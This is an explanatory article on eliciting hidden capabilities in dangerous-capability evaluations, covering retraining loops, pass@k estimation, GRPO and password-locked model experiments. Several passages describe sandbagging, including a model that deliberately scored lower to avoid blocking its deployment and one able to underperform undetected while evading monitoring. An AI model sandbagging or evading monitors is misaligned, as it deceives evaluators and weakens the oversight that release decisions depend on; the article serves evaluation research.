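# Retraining a model on its own successes to test for dangerous capabilities

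## Why can a prompted test miss what a model is able to do?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies run these tests on their language models before release, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a simple version that the institute had used for months, in which testers prompt the model with hundreds of questions and software scores the answers. More elaborate tests give the model tools and a target, such as a program with a security flaw, and check whether it can produce a working attack.

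The score on a prompted test records what the model did under one set of conditions, while the risk depends on what it could do for someone who tries harder. Elicitation is any effort to close that gap, through better prompts, tools or further training. One training method is a loop in which evaluators sample many attempts at a task, keep those that pass a check, train the model on them, and repeat. The loop is most useful for tasks where nobody can write a good solution for the model to learn from.

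Missing an ability matters because developers widely use these evaluations to decide when to apply extra safety measures, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for hacking. It applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or that can carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached this level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which it used tools, and held back internal use until the model had been through an alignment evaluation. If the tests had missed the ability, OpenAI could have released the same model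 with much weaker protections. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists safeguards, monitoring after release, and restrictions on access as the likely gaps in such a case.

### What it means to have a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines three terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for at least one "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. For translating single words from French to English, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from some party, such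 as an outside auditor, if a prompt that brings it out exists but that party does not know it, so the same capability can be hidden from the auditor but not from the developer.

Under these definitions, one working prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability. Showing that the model lacks it is harder, because every reasonable prompt would have to fail, including those no one has thought of, and an untried prompt might work even after a thousand others have failed.

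The definition also leaves out abilities that no reasonable prompt brings out but a little further training would. This matters for risk because, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, users who hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or who can fine-tune it through the developer's service, could exploit those abilities too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead sets the target as the score that the model would reach with about as much enhancement, by fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation at run time, as a motivated bad actor would apply. That target fits the purpose better, but it gives evaluators no stopping point, because some further way of raising the score always exists. The paper describes the right amount of effort as an open question.

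### Why a capable model can score low

Wording and format alone can lower a model's score. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work by Perez and others, who found that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The only difference was the text before the question. Missing tools have a similar effect. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists remedies such as prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line, and an agent scaffold (software that guides the model through repeated steps). It estimates that elicitation could improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute. That range covers elicitation techniques in general and is a poor guide to any one dangerous task, but it suggests how much a careless test can underestimate a model.

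Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal counts as a failure. OpenAI tested Astra on TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions about what went wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures. The model scored 48.44 per cent, or 63.46 per cent after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment drops the refused questions, Astra refused roughly a quarter of them. The adjusted score is then accurate only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, and it might have done better or worse. Both scores are above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4 per cent, so the adjustment did not change the conclusion here, but a difference of fifteen points could easily do so in a closer case.

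A cleaner remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, one that does not refuse, and OpenAI does this for its most serious biological tests. This does not always raise the scores. The helpful-only model scored 0.35 against Astra's 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, and 0.45 against 0.42 on a task about which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. Evidently, refusals were not holding those scores down.

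A prompted test can miss an ability when the model produces correct answers only rarely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early programming model, on 164 hand-written problems and ran unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) on every answer. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2 per cent with 100 attempts at each. Three of the problems shown in the paper had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. On the last, a single attempt fails 199 times in 200, so an evaluator who looked at one answer would almost certainly conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem. An attacker who can easily check attempts can keep trying until one works.

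The remaining cause is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Developers can also cause something similar by accident. Taylor and colleagues mention that penalising only open refusals may teach a model to give bad answers instead, without saying that it is doing so.

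Researchers disagree about how worrying sandbagging is, and the evidence is changing. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that even basic monitoring would probably catch current models if they sandbagged. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had reported that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. If the model tried this covertly, according to a line from the system card quoted in the newsletter Transformer, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The testers had instructed Astra to do this, so the result doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted, but the ability alone makes a low score harder to rely on.

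These causes can all produce similar scores. An evaluator can spot refusals by reading the answers, and can find rare successes by drawing enough samples. But a model that sandbags consistently can keep giving plausible wrong answers however many samples the evaluator draws, and a better prompt helps only if it happens to get the model to show what it can do.

The best score found by prompting is a lower limit on capability, because trying another prompt can raise it but never lower it. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly point out that people keep discovering new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), so the known ones show only part of what is accessible. The lower limit holds only if the successes are real. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result. In one task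 the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that. Deciding whether to release a model usually requires an upper limit, which depends on further assumptions about how hard the evaluator tried.

### Measuring rare successes

Evaluators describe rare success with two quantities. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a task, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Running exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives a noisy answer, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

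pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, then average over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all failures. The fraction is thus the chance that k attempts picked at random from the pile contain no success.

If 3 of 12 attempts are correct and k is 4, there are C(9, 4) = 126 ways to pick four failures and C(12, 4) = 495 ways to pick any four attempts. The pass@4 estimate is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75. Pass@1 for the same task is 3/12, or 0.25.

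Putting that 0.25 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.68, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. The curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so random errors in the estimate of p raise the average estimated chance of failure and so lower the average estimate of pass@k. The formula with combinations avoids this bias because any k of the n independent attempts are a fair trial of k attempts, and the formula averages over all such trials.

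Neither formula helps if the evaluator has seen no successes. With c = 0 the estimate is zero for every k, yet a model with a true success rate of 0.005 on a task will fail all 100 attempts about 61 per cent of the time. Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a test tuned for one attempt would underestimate that model's chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

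Pass@k also assumes that a *grader*, which can be a program, a person or a model, can tell which attempt succeeded. A good grader helps a great deal even before any training begins. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a variant of Codex, using 100 attempts per problem. Picking the attempt that passed the unit tests solved 77.5 per cent of problems, while picking the one the model rated most probable solved 44.5 per cent.

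### Training on other people's solutions or on the model's own

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on pairs of prompts and responses, which adjusts a model's weights to make each response more probable given its prompt. When the response is a worked solution written by a person or another model, it is called a *demonstration*. Chen and colleagues created Codex-S this way, by fine-tuning Codex on correctly written functions, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 28.8 to 37.7 per cent.

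In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. No one has to know how to do the task, as long as the grader can recognise when it is done.

Good demonstrations make it much easier for an evaluator to find out what a model can do. Roger and Greenblatt, in a post accompanying the 2024 paper, argue that a model would struggle to keep giving poor answers after training on many good examples of the same task, because the training continues until good answers become probable. Taylor and colleagues found that a single correct demonstration restored full performance in models that other researchers had trained to underperform. Their demonstrations came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones under test. An evaluator testing the strongest model in existence has no stronger model to supply demonstrations.

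Training a model on weak demonstrations can leave much of its ability hidden. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports an experiment in which training sandbagging models recovered 88 per cent of their true capability on mathematics questions, but only 36 per cent when the supervisor was very weak. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the humans demonstrating the task.

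It is unclear how often evaluators are in that position. A commenter on Roger's *Password-locked models* (2023), a post that proposed testing elicitation on models with deliberately hidden abilities, objected that the right output is known for many worrying capabilities. For example, an evaluator can ask multiple-choice questions about virology and already have the answers. Roger agreed that such cases exist but considered them the easy ones, because the evaluator can fine-tune the model on some of the questions and test it on the rest. He was interested in tasks where people can check a good answer but cannot produce one.

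Those tasks look more common in 2026 than they did then. A demonstration for a quiz needs only an answer key, but a demonstration of an attack on a hardened browser would need the whole chain of steps. When OpenAI tested Astra on browser flaws disclosed after its training data ended, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The testers could hardly have written out those attacks beforehand, though they might have supplied similar examples. A program can check whether the attack code ran.

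In that situation the model's own successes are the obvious training material, and collecting them takes only a grader and enough attempts, provided the model sometimes succeeds. Roger and Greenblatt stress that reinforcement learning works by raising or lowering the probability of behaviour that has already appeared, so it may never reinforce a solution that the model doesn't sample.

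## How does a loop of sampling, filtering and retraining work?

The loop needs a model, a set of tasks, and a grader that marks each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. A full run goes like this:

1. The evaluator divides the tasks into a training set, a validation set for deciding when to stop, and a test set that stays out of the loop until the end.
2. The model makes several attempts at every training task, at a temperature high enough for the attempts to differ.
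3. The grader marks each attempt.
4. The evaluator discards the failures and any exact duplicates, and may limit how many successes one task can contribute.
5. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on the remaining attempts.
6. The evaluator measures the new model on the validation set. If the score has risen, the new model makes the attempts for another round from step 2. If it has not, the loop stops.
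7. The evaluator runs the best model on the test set and reports that score.

Sampling many attempts and discarding those that fail a check is called *rejection sampling*. Researchers call a single pass of sampling, filtering and retraining *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. When each round samples from the model that the previous round produced, the loop is a form of *expert iteration*.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran such a loop on Google's PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data*. The models made 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 at each of 2,342 introductory programming problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

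Their results show why the test set has to stay separate. Accuracy on the training problems rose with every round. On new mathematics problems it rose only a little after the first round, and on new programming problems it fell in the second, probably because the model was overfitting to a small training set. Overfitting is a greater danger for an evaluator who has only a few dozen realistic hacking tasks. A model that has trained on its own successful attack can repeat it from memory, so its score on that target is weak evidence of how it would do on a new one.

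### Where the loop came from

Expert iteration began with board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a hexagonal grid and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The "expert" was a tree search, a slow program that simulates thousands of continuations before it picks a move. The "apprentice" was a neural network that picks a move almost instantly. The network learned to imitate the search and then guided it towards promising moves, which gave the network better moves to imitate. A search guided by a trained network won 97 per cent of its games against the same search without one.

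The language-model versions described here replace the tree search with repeated sampling and a grader. The best of many attempts is better than a typical one, so the model has something better than its usual output to imitate.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning before each answer, and kept the reasoning for training only if the answer was right. They noticed that this stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failures add nothing to the training data. So for each failed problem, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. The model started with under 1 per cent accuracy at adding two-digit numbers. After 16 rounds, it reached 89.5 per cent on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on answers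 without reasoning.

Hints require someone to know the answer, and having the answer must not let the model skip the task. Many hacking exercises hide a secret string on the target machine as proof of a break-in, and a model that already has the string can submit it without breaking in. Even in mathematics, Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that hints produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

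*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) trained a chatbot to give more helpful and less harmful replies, which could not be graded simply as right or wrong. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scored several replies to each prompt, and the loop kept the highest-scoring one. The scores therefore only have to rank replies to the same prompt correctly. Ranking adds nothing when the grader gives only 0 or 1, and the evaluator has to drop any prompt on which every attempt failed, because the "best" attempt would also be a failure.

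Dong and colleagues kept training the same model from round to round, as did ReST, a similar method from later in 2023. In their method, ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues went back to the base model each round and fine-tuned it on the newest successes, as STaR had done. The two approaches did about equally well on the kind of programming problem used in training, but restarting did clearly better on a separate set of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues had written for Codex. Restarting therefore seems to do less damage to the model's other skills. Repeating the loop also helped slightly, as three rounds on the mathematics problems scored 41.9 per cent, while one round with three times as many attempts scored 40.3.

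Today's reasoning models mostly learn by other forms of reinforcement learning. According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained mainly by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the same shift in openly published recipes, from learned preference scores to answers a program can check. The most common algorithm in that work is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced.

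The older loop is still useful for elicitation because it requires only the ability to sample from a model and fine-tune it. An outside tester can therefore run the loop without access to the developer's training code. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise used simple reinforcement learning to recover abilities from password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

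### What the filter does to the probabilities

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives attempt y on problem x, and r(x,y) for the grader's mark, 0 or 1. The model's success rate on the problem is the total probability of its correct attempts:

p(x) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y)

Discarding the failures leaves attempts with the distribution

q(y|x) = π(y|x) r(x,y) / p(x)

Filtering sets the probability of every failure to zero, and dividing by p(x), the model's success rate on problem x, scales up the probabilities of the successes until they sum to one. Suppose a model finds one correct solution 1.5 per cent of the time, finds another 0.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Its success rate is 2 per cent, so after filtering the two solutions have probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent, still in the ratio three to one. Filtering adds no new solutions, and a problem with p(x) = 0 contributes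 no data.

The formula also shows why the grader's accuracy matters, because q contains whatever the grader marks as 1. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 1 per cent of failures. If the model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, about 2 per cent of the kept attempts are false successes. If it solves a problem only 2 per cent of the time, about a third of them are. A grader that looks reliable on easy tasks can therefore fill the training data for hard ones with mistakes or tricks.

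### Why training on successes raises the success rate

Fine-tuning on an attempt y moves the model's weights in the direction ∇log π(y|x), where ∇, the gradient, is the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. Suppose that the model makes the same number of attempts at every problem and trains on all the successes. The average contribution of one attempt at problem x to the first step is

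Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y r(x,y) ∇π(y|x) = ∇p(x)

The first equality uses the rule ∇log π = ∇π/π. The second holds because the grader's marks do not depend on the model's weights. So the first step, if small enough, raises p(x) for a single problem. With many problems, it raises the average success rate, though some individual rates may fall because the model uses the same weights for every problem. The simplest policy-gradient method steps in the same direction. Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust a model's weights directly according to the scores of its attempts.

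The equality holds only while the attempts come from the model being updated. After the first step the attempts are slightly out of date, and further training pulls the model towards imitating q. A model restarted from the base in round two trains on another model's attempts from the first step. Singh and colleagues instead justify the later rounds by showing that alternately filtering and refitting never reduces a lower bound on log p(x), provided that each refit finds the best match to the filtered data. The guarantee covers only the training problems, and a model could match q on those by memorising them.

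A second version of the loop gives every problem equal weight by averaging over its successes, or by keeping just one at random. The contribution of problem x is then

Σ_y q(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇p(x)/p(x) = ∇log p(x)

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this result and the corresponding ones for other algorithms. Raising log p(x) favours hard problems, because increasing the success rate from 2 to 4 per cent raises the logarithm as much as increasing it from 30 to 60 per cent.

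Equal weighting is only approximate in practice, because a problem enters the data only if at least one attempt succeeds. With T attempts, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^T, so ∇p(x) gets the weight (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p instead of 1/p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this weight corresponds to a different objective, which moves from p(x) at T = 1 towards log p(x) as T grows. For a problem with a 2 per cent success rate and ten attempts, the weight is about 9, compared with the ideal 50. Extra attempts therefore increase the training's emphasis on hard problems as well as reducing noise.

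### An example with 100 problems

Imagine 100 training problems, with ten attempts at each:

| Problems | Success rate | Expected successes | Expected problems with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easier | 30% | 120 | 38.9 |
| 40 hard | 2% | 8 | 7.3 |
| 20 out of reach | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | 128 | 46.2 |

If the evaluator trains on every success, the hard problems supply 8 of the 128 examples, or about 6 per cent, although they make up 40 per cent of the problems. Keeping one success per problem raises their share to 7.3 of 46.2 examples, or about 16 per cent. Roughly 33 of the 40 hard problems are missing from the data either way.

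The next round's results depend on how far the training carries over from one group of problems to the other. Suppose first that it doubles both success rates, to 60 and 4 per cent. The model produces 240 successes on easier problems and 16 on hard ones, so the hard share of all successes is still 6 per cent. Under the one-per-problem rule, the hard share grows to about 25 per cent, because the number of hard problems with a success rises from about 7 to 13, while nearly all the easier problems were already in the data.

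Suppose the first round taught the model only tricks that work on easier problems. The success rate doubles on those problems and stays at 2 per cent on the hard ones. Hard problems' share of all successes then falls to 3 per cent, so the next round's training is weighted even more towards easier problems. Keeping one success per problem holds the share at about 15 per cent, but the number of hard problems in the data doesn't grow. The 20 problems with no successes add nothing to the data in either case, unless training on the others happens to enable the model to solve them.

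Real loops produce similar proportions. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), a small model made 192 attempts at each of 100 counting problems, 34 of them hard. Chaudhry kept 7,961 successes, and only 595 of them, about 7 per cent, came from the hard problems. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a training set that other researchers had built by rejection sampling from a standard collection of mathematics problems. The hardest level was the largest in the original collection, but more than half of its problems were missing from the training set, and it supplied only 10.5 per cent of the solutions.

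One remedy is to make more attempts at problems the model rarely solves. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) increases the number of attempts in stages as the problems get harder, for example from 2 to 10 to 100. In the invented example, 100 attempts at each of the 40 hard problems would yield at least one success on about 35 of them. Davis and Recht describe a stricter rule, in which the model keeps trying each problem until it has a fixed number of successes. This gives exactly the log p(x) objective, but a problem with a 2 per cent success rate needs 50 attempts per success on average, and the model would never stop trying a problem with a success rate of zero.

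Researchers have not settled whether hard problems deserve the extra weight. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer log p(x) to p(x), since a sufficiently flexible model that fully maximised either one would solve every problem. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports a large practical difference. In an image-classification test, plain reinforcement learning made almost no progress from a low starting success rate, even with very many attempts per image. Averaging over successes came close to ordinary supervised training once there were enough attempts. These positions are compatible because two objectives can have the same best solution but differ in how quickly training reaches it. Speed at low success rates matters a great deal to an evaluator, who has time for only a few rounds and cares most about rare successes.

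### Learning from failures as well

The filtering loop throws failures away, while GRPO uses them. For each problem it takes a group of attempts and gives attempt i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's marks) / (standard deviation of the group's marks)

Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the success scores 3 and each failure scores about −0.33. If all ten attempts fail or all ten succeed, every score is zero and the problem has no effect on that update. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls such sets of attempts "silent groups". Like the filtering loop, GRPO therefore cannot start learning from a problem until an attempt succeeds, but it does stop training on problems that the model always solves.

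GRPO also gives hard problems extra weight. The table compares the weight each method puts on ∇p(x), using the formulas in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. The GRPO row applies when groups are large.

| Method | Weight | At p = 30% | At p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on every success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One success per problem, ten attempts | (1 − (1 − p)^10)/p | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2.2 | 7.1 |
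| Exact log p(x) | 1/p | 3.3 | 50 |

GRPO favours the 2 per cent problem over the 30 per cent one by a factor of about 3.3, and keeping one success out of ten attempts favours it by a factor of about 2.8. The two methods are close on this measure, so any large gap between them in practice probably has another cause, such as whether they use failures or how often the model makes fresh attempts.

Estimates of that gap vary between experiments. Xiong and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on three tests started at 23.6 per cent. RAFT, which trains only on successes, raised it to 52.3 per cent, and GRPO raised it to 56.3. A version of RAFT that corrected for out-of-date attempts and limited the size of each update reached 56.1. RAFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but training only on successes quickly made the model's attempts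 less varied, and GRPO overtook it. The loss of variety matters for elicitation because a loop that stops sampling unusual approaches is less likely to find a rare solution.

Chaudhry found a much wider gap on the counting problems. The base model solved 67.3 per cent of the test problems when it gave its most probable answer. After one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on problems that the base model sometimes solved, it solved 66.9 per cent. GRPO, with the same problems and the same grader, reached 77.8 per cent. Most of GRPO's gain came from the hard problems. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, since Chaudhry searched over 27 training runs to find good settings for the filtering method and did no search for GRPO.

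The two experiments differ in how often the model made new attempts. Xiong and colleagues sampled new attempts from the current model for each batch of 1,024 problems. Chaudhry's single-round method used one set of attempts from the base model, while GRPO sampled new ones at each of its 300 steps. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtering and retraining, accuracy rose to 70.1 per cent, which closed about 30 per cent of the gap. Frequent resampling may therefore explain part of the disagreement, but the experiments also used different models and tasks, and Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems available, compared with Chaudhry's 100.

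Chaudhry's setting is closer to an evaluator's in one respect, because it has few training problems. An evaluator who had run a single round there would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the model was already performing as well as it could, even though its score was about 11 points below what it reached with GRPO.

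## Can training recover a capability that was hidden on purpose?

Chaudhry could tell that one round of filtering had stopped about 11 points short only because GRPO raised the same model's score further. An evaluator with a new model has no such reference point. If training raises the score on a hacking test from 20 to 35 per cent, the evaluator can't tell from that result whether the model's real limit is 36 per cent or 80 per cent.

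Researchers get around this by taking a skill they have already measured and hiding it. They train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, apply an elicitation method that makes no use of the password, and see how much of the skill comes back. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express the outcome as a fraction:

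R = (score after elicitation − score while locked) / (score with the password − score while locked)

If a model scores 10 per cent while locked, 50 per cent with the password and 42 per cent after training, then training has recovered 32 of the 40 hidden percentage points, so R is 0.8. R can exceed 1 if training improves the model beyond what the password brings out.

Researchers who hide a skill behind a password also know in advance that the model has it, because they can use the password to bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that with an ordinary model, it is not always clear whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or restored a lost one. Natural examples of hidden skills would be more convincing, but the few that are known are not enough for a systematic study.

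### How the lock works

The founding experiment is the 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues. Their locking data contained each problem x twice, once with a weak answer and once with a strong one:

D_lock = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

Fine-tuning on this mixture produced a model that gave strong answers when the password, an ordinary sentence, surrounded the problem and weak answers otherwise. In 80 per cent of the weak examples, different text replaced the password, so that the model would learn to respond only to the password, not to other odd additions to the prompt.

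The strong answers for code and mathematics came from a seven-billion-parameter model that the researchers had first trained to do the task well. The weak answers came from a model in the older Pythia family, usually with one billion parameters. The weak model often made no meaningful attempt at a problem on its own, so the researchers trained it to imitate the strong answers as well as it could. They wanted to represent an evaluator who can at least get a model to try, for example by showing it poor human attempts.

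| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden skill | Weak model | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining a bug in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations by GPT-4 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

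The researchers set aside 10 per cent of the problems for training the weak model, 40 per cent for locking, 30 per cent for elicitation and 20 per cent for the final measurement. The score was the share of problems the model solved with its most probable answer. The code problems were fairly easy because the researchers kept only those GPT-4 could solve.

### What the model's own successes recovered

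Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden skill using only a grader. In each round of expert iteration, the current model made one attempt at each of 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts. They ran 50 rounds, or 32,000 graded attempts. They had also tried keeping 16 or 256 attempts per round, but 64 worked best for the same amount of computation. A run took about three hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, which makes this a small experiment for a company that trains such models.

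The best 64 attempts could include failures. The grader marked each attempt 0 or 1, and the selection rule broke ties at random, so failures filled the remaining places whenever fewer than 64 attempts succeeded. A model with a 2 per cent success rate would produce about 13 successes in a round, and the other 51 training examples would be wrong answers. Even so, successes would make up 20 per cent of the training data, ten times their share of the model's attempts. A model that learned to match this data exactly would raise its success rate from 2 to 20 per cent in one round, though real fine-tuning is less efficient.

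The same arithmetic shows why the starting success rate matters so much. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, a round would yield 1.3 successes on average, and 28 per cent of rounds would yield none. At a rate of zero, every round would train the model on 64 of its own failures.

On writing code and explaining bugs, expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance, provided that the locked model already performed well enough without the password. It did worse on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at competition mathematics, because there were rarely correct answers to reinforce. The researchers also locked models to produce random text when the password was absent. Expert iteration failed on these models, although they still had the skill when given the password.

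The same method can recover most of a hidden skill or none of it, depending on how the model behaves before training. The experiment does not establish a success rate above which the method is reliable. An evaluator who sees no improvement after 50 rounds would need to know how many successes went into the training data before drawing a conclusion.

### Does it matter which loop?

Greenblatt and colleagues compared expert iteration with three other methods. One was a baseline in which the weak Pythia model generated all the candidate answers. The researchers filtered these in the same way and trained the locked model on the best ones. Because Pythia never improved, the quality of the candidates stayed the same throughout.

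The other two methods used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two answers to the same problem and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Plain DPO always took both answers from the original locked model, while iterated DPO took them from the latest trained model. Each version ran for 12 rounds, with two answers to each of 1,100 problems per round, for a total of 26,400 graded attempts.

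DPO learns from failures as well as successes, but when answers are marked 0 or 1, each pair must contain one success and one failure to be useful. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is 2p(1 − p). At a 2 per cent success rate, about 43 of the 1,100 pairs would be useful, and at 20 per cent about 352 would be. Like expert iteration, iterated DPO therefore has little to learn from at the start and learns faster once successes become common.

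Expert iteration and iterated DPO were the two methods that recovered most of the hidden performance on code and bug explanations. Both draw new attempts from the model as it improves. This is consistent with Chaudhry's results on counting problems, where three rounds of filtering and retraining worked better than one. The researchers also tried PPO, a more complex reinforcement-learning algorithm, but had difficulty getting it to work, which is another practical reason to prefer the simpler methods.

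These experiments all assumed a reliable grader. The grader for bug explanations needed a good answer in advance, because it compared the model's explanation with GPT-4's reference explanation and passed it if the two were similar enough. The researchers set the similarity threshold using 50 explanations they had labelled by hand. An evaluator with no demonstrations could not build that grader. The code task is closer to the case that matters for hacking, because its grader only ran the program and compared its output with the expected output.

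In a variation, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rate the code instead of scoring it 0 or 1. Training became slightly faster, but the models eventually got worse at the task because the answers GPT-3.5 rated highest were not always correct programs.

On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on the *weak* answers raised its score a little, as though any further training partly unlocked it. This effect could account for some of the loop's gains. Greenblatt and colleagues think it is unlikely to explain much, because the loop also worked well in settings where weak answers had no such effect. However, they found the effect hard to remove and did so reliably only for the multiple-choice questions.

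### One good demonstration against thousands of attempts

Training on good demonstrations recovered the hidden skills with far less effort. On tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one demonstration to recover most of the performance, and 512 were not much better than four. On multiple-choice questions, they needed a few hundred. They suggest this is because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

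Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked others. Training on algebra problems alone restored performance across MATH just as well as training on the full range of problems, even in a model with a separate password for each subject. For a model locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped with the other. When the researchers left a subject out of the locking data and took the demonstrations from that subject, unlocking was no easier, because the lock had spread to it anyway.

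Bug explanations were an exception to the quick recovery. The model stayed well below its score with the password no matter how many reference explanations the researchers trained it on. Training it on the strong model's own answers closed the gap. The strong model had learned this task partly by reinforcement learning, and its explanations had become better than the references, so imitating the references could not bring out the full skill, even though they were good by ordinary standards.

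Training on weaker demonstrations recovered less of the hidden capability. The researchers trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which was better than the weak models but worse than the locked models with the password. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, probably because they could not copy all of its mistakes, but they often stayed far below their scores with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't fix this. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that the same problem might have affected a test of Claude 3, which Anthropic had fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to measure its hacking skills and its knowledge of biological and other weapons. If Claude 3 could do much more than the earlier version, that training might not have brought out its full ability.

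Imitation moves a model towards the level of whoever wrote the demonstrations. Retraining a model on its own successes doesn't have that limit, because the grader keeps whatever works and each round starts from a better model. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that simple reinforcement learning can often produce answers better than the best available demonstrations. But the model must succeed at least once before it has anything to train on, and a demonstration can supply a success that the model would never have produced on its own.

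In another variation, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few intermediate-quality answers from Pythia-7B before starting reinforcement learning. The models often reached high scores in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone. This worked best when the researchers stopped fine-tuning earlier than they would have based on the validation score. Too much imitation presumably makes the model's attempts more uniform, which leaves less variety for the grader to select from.

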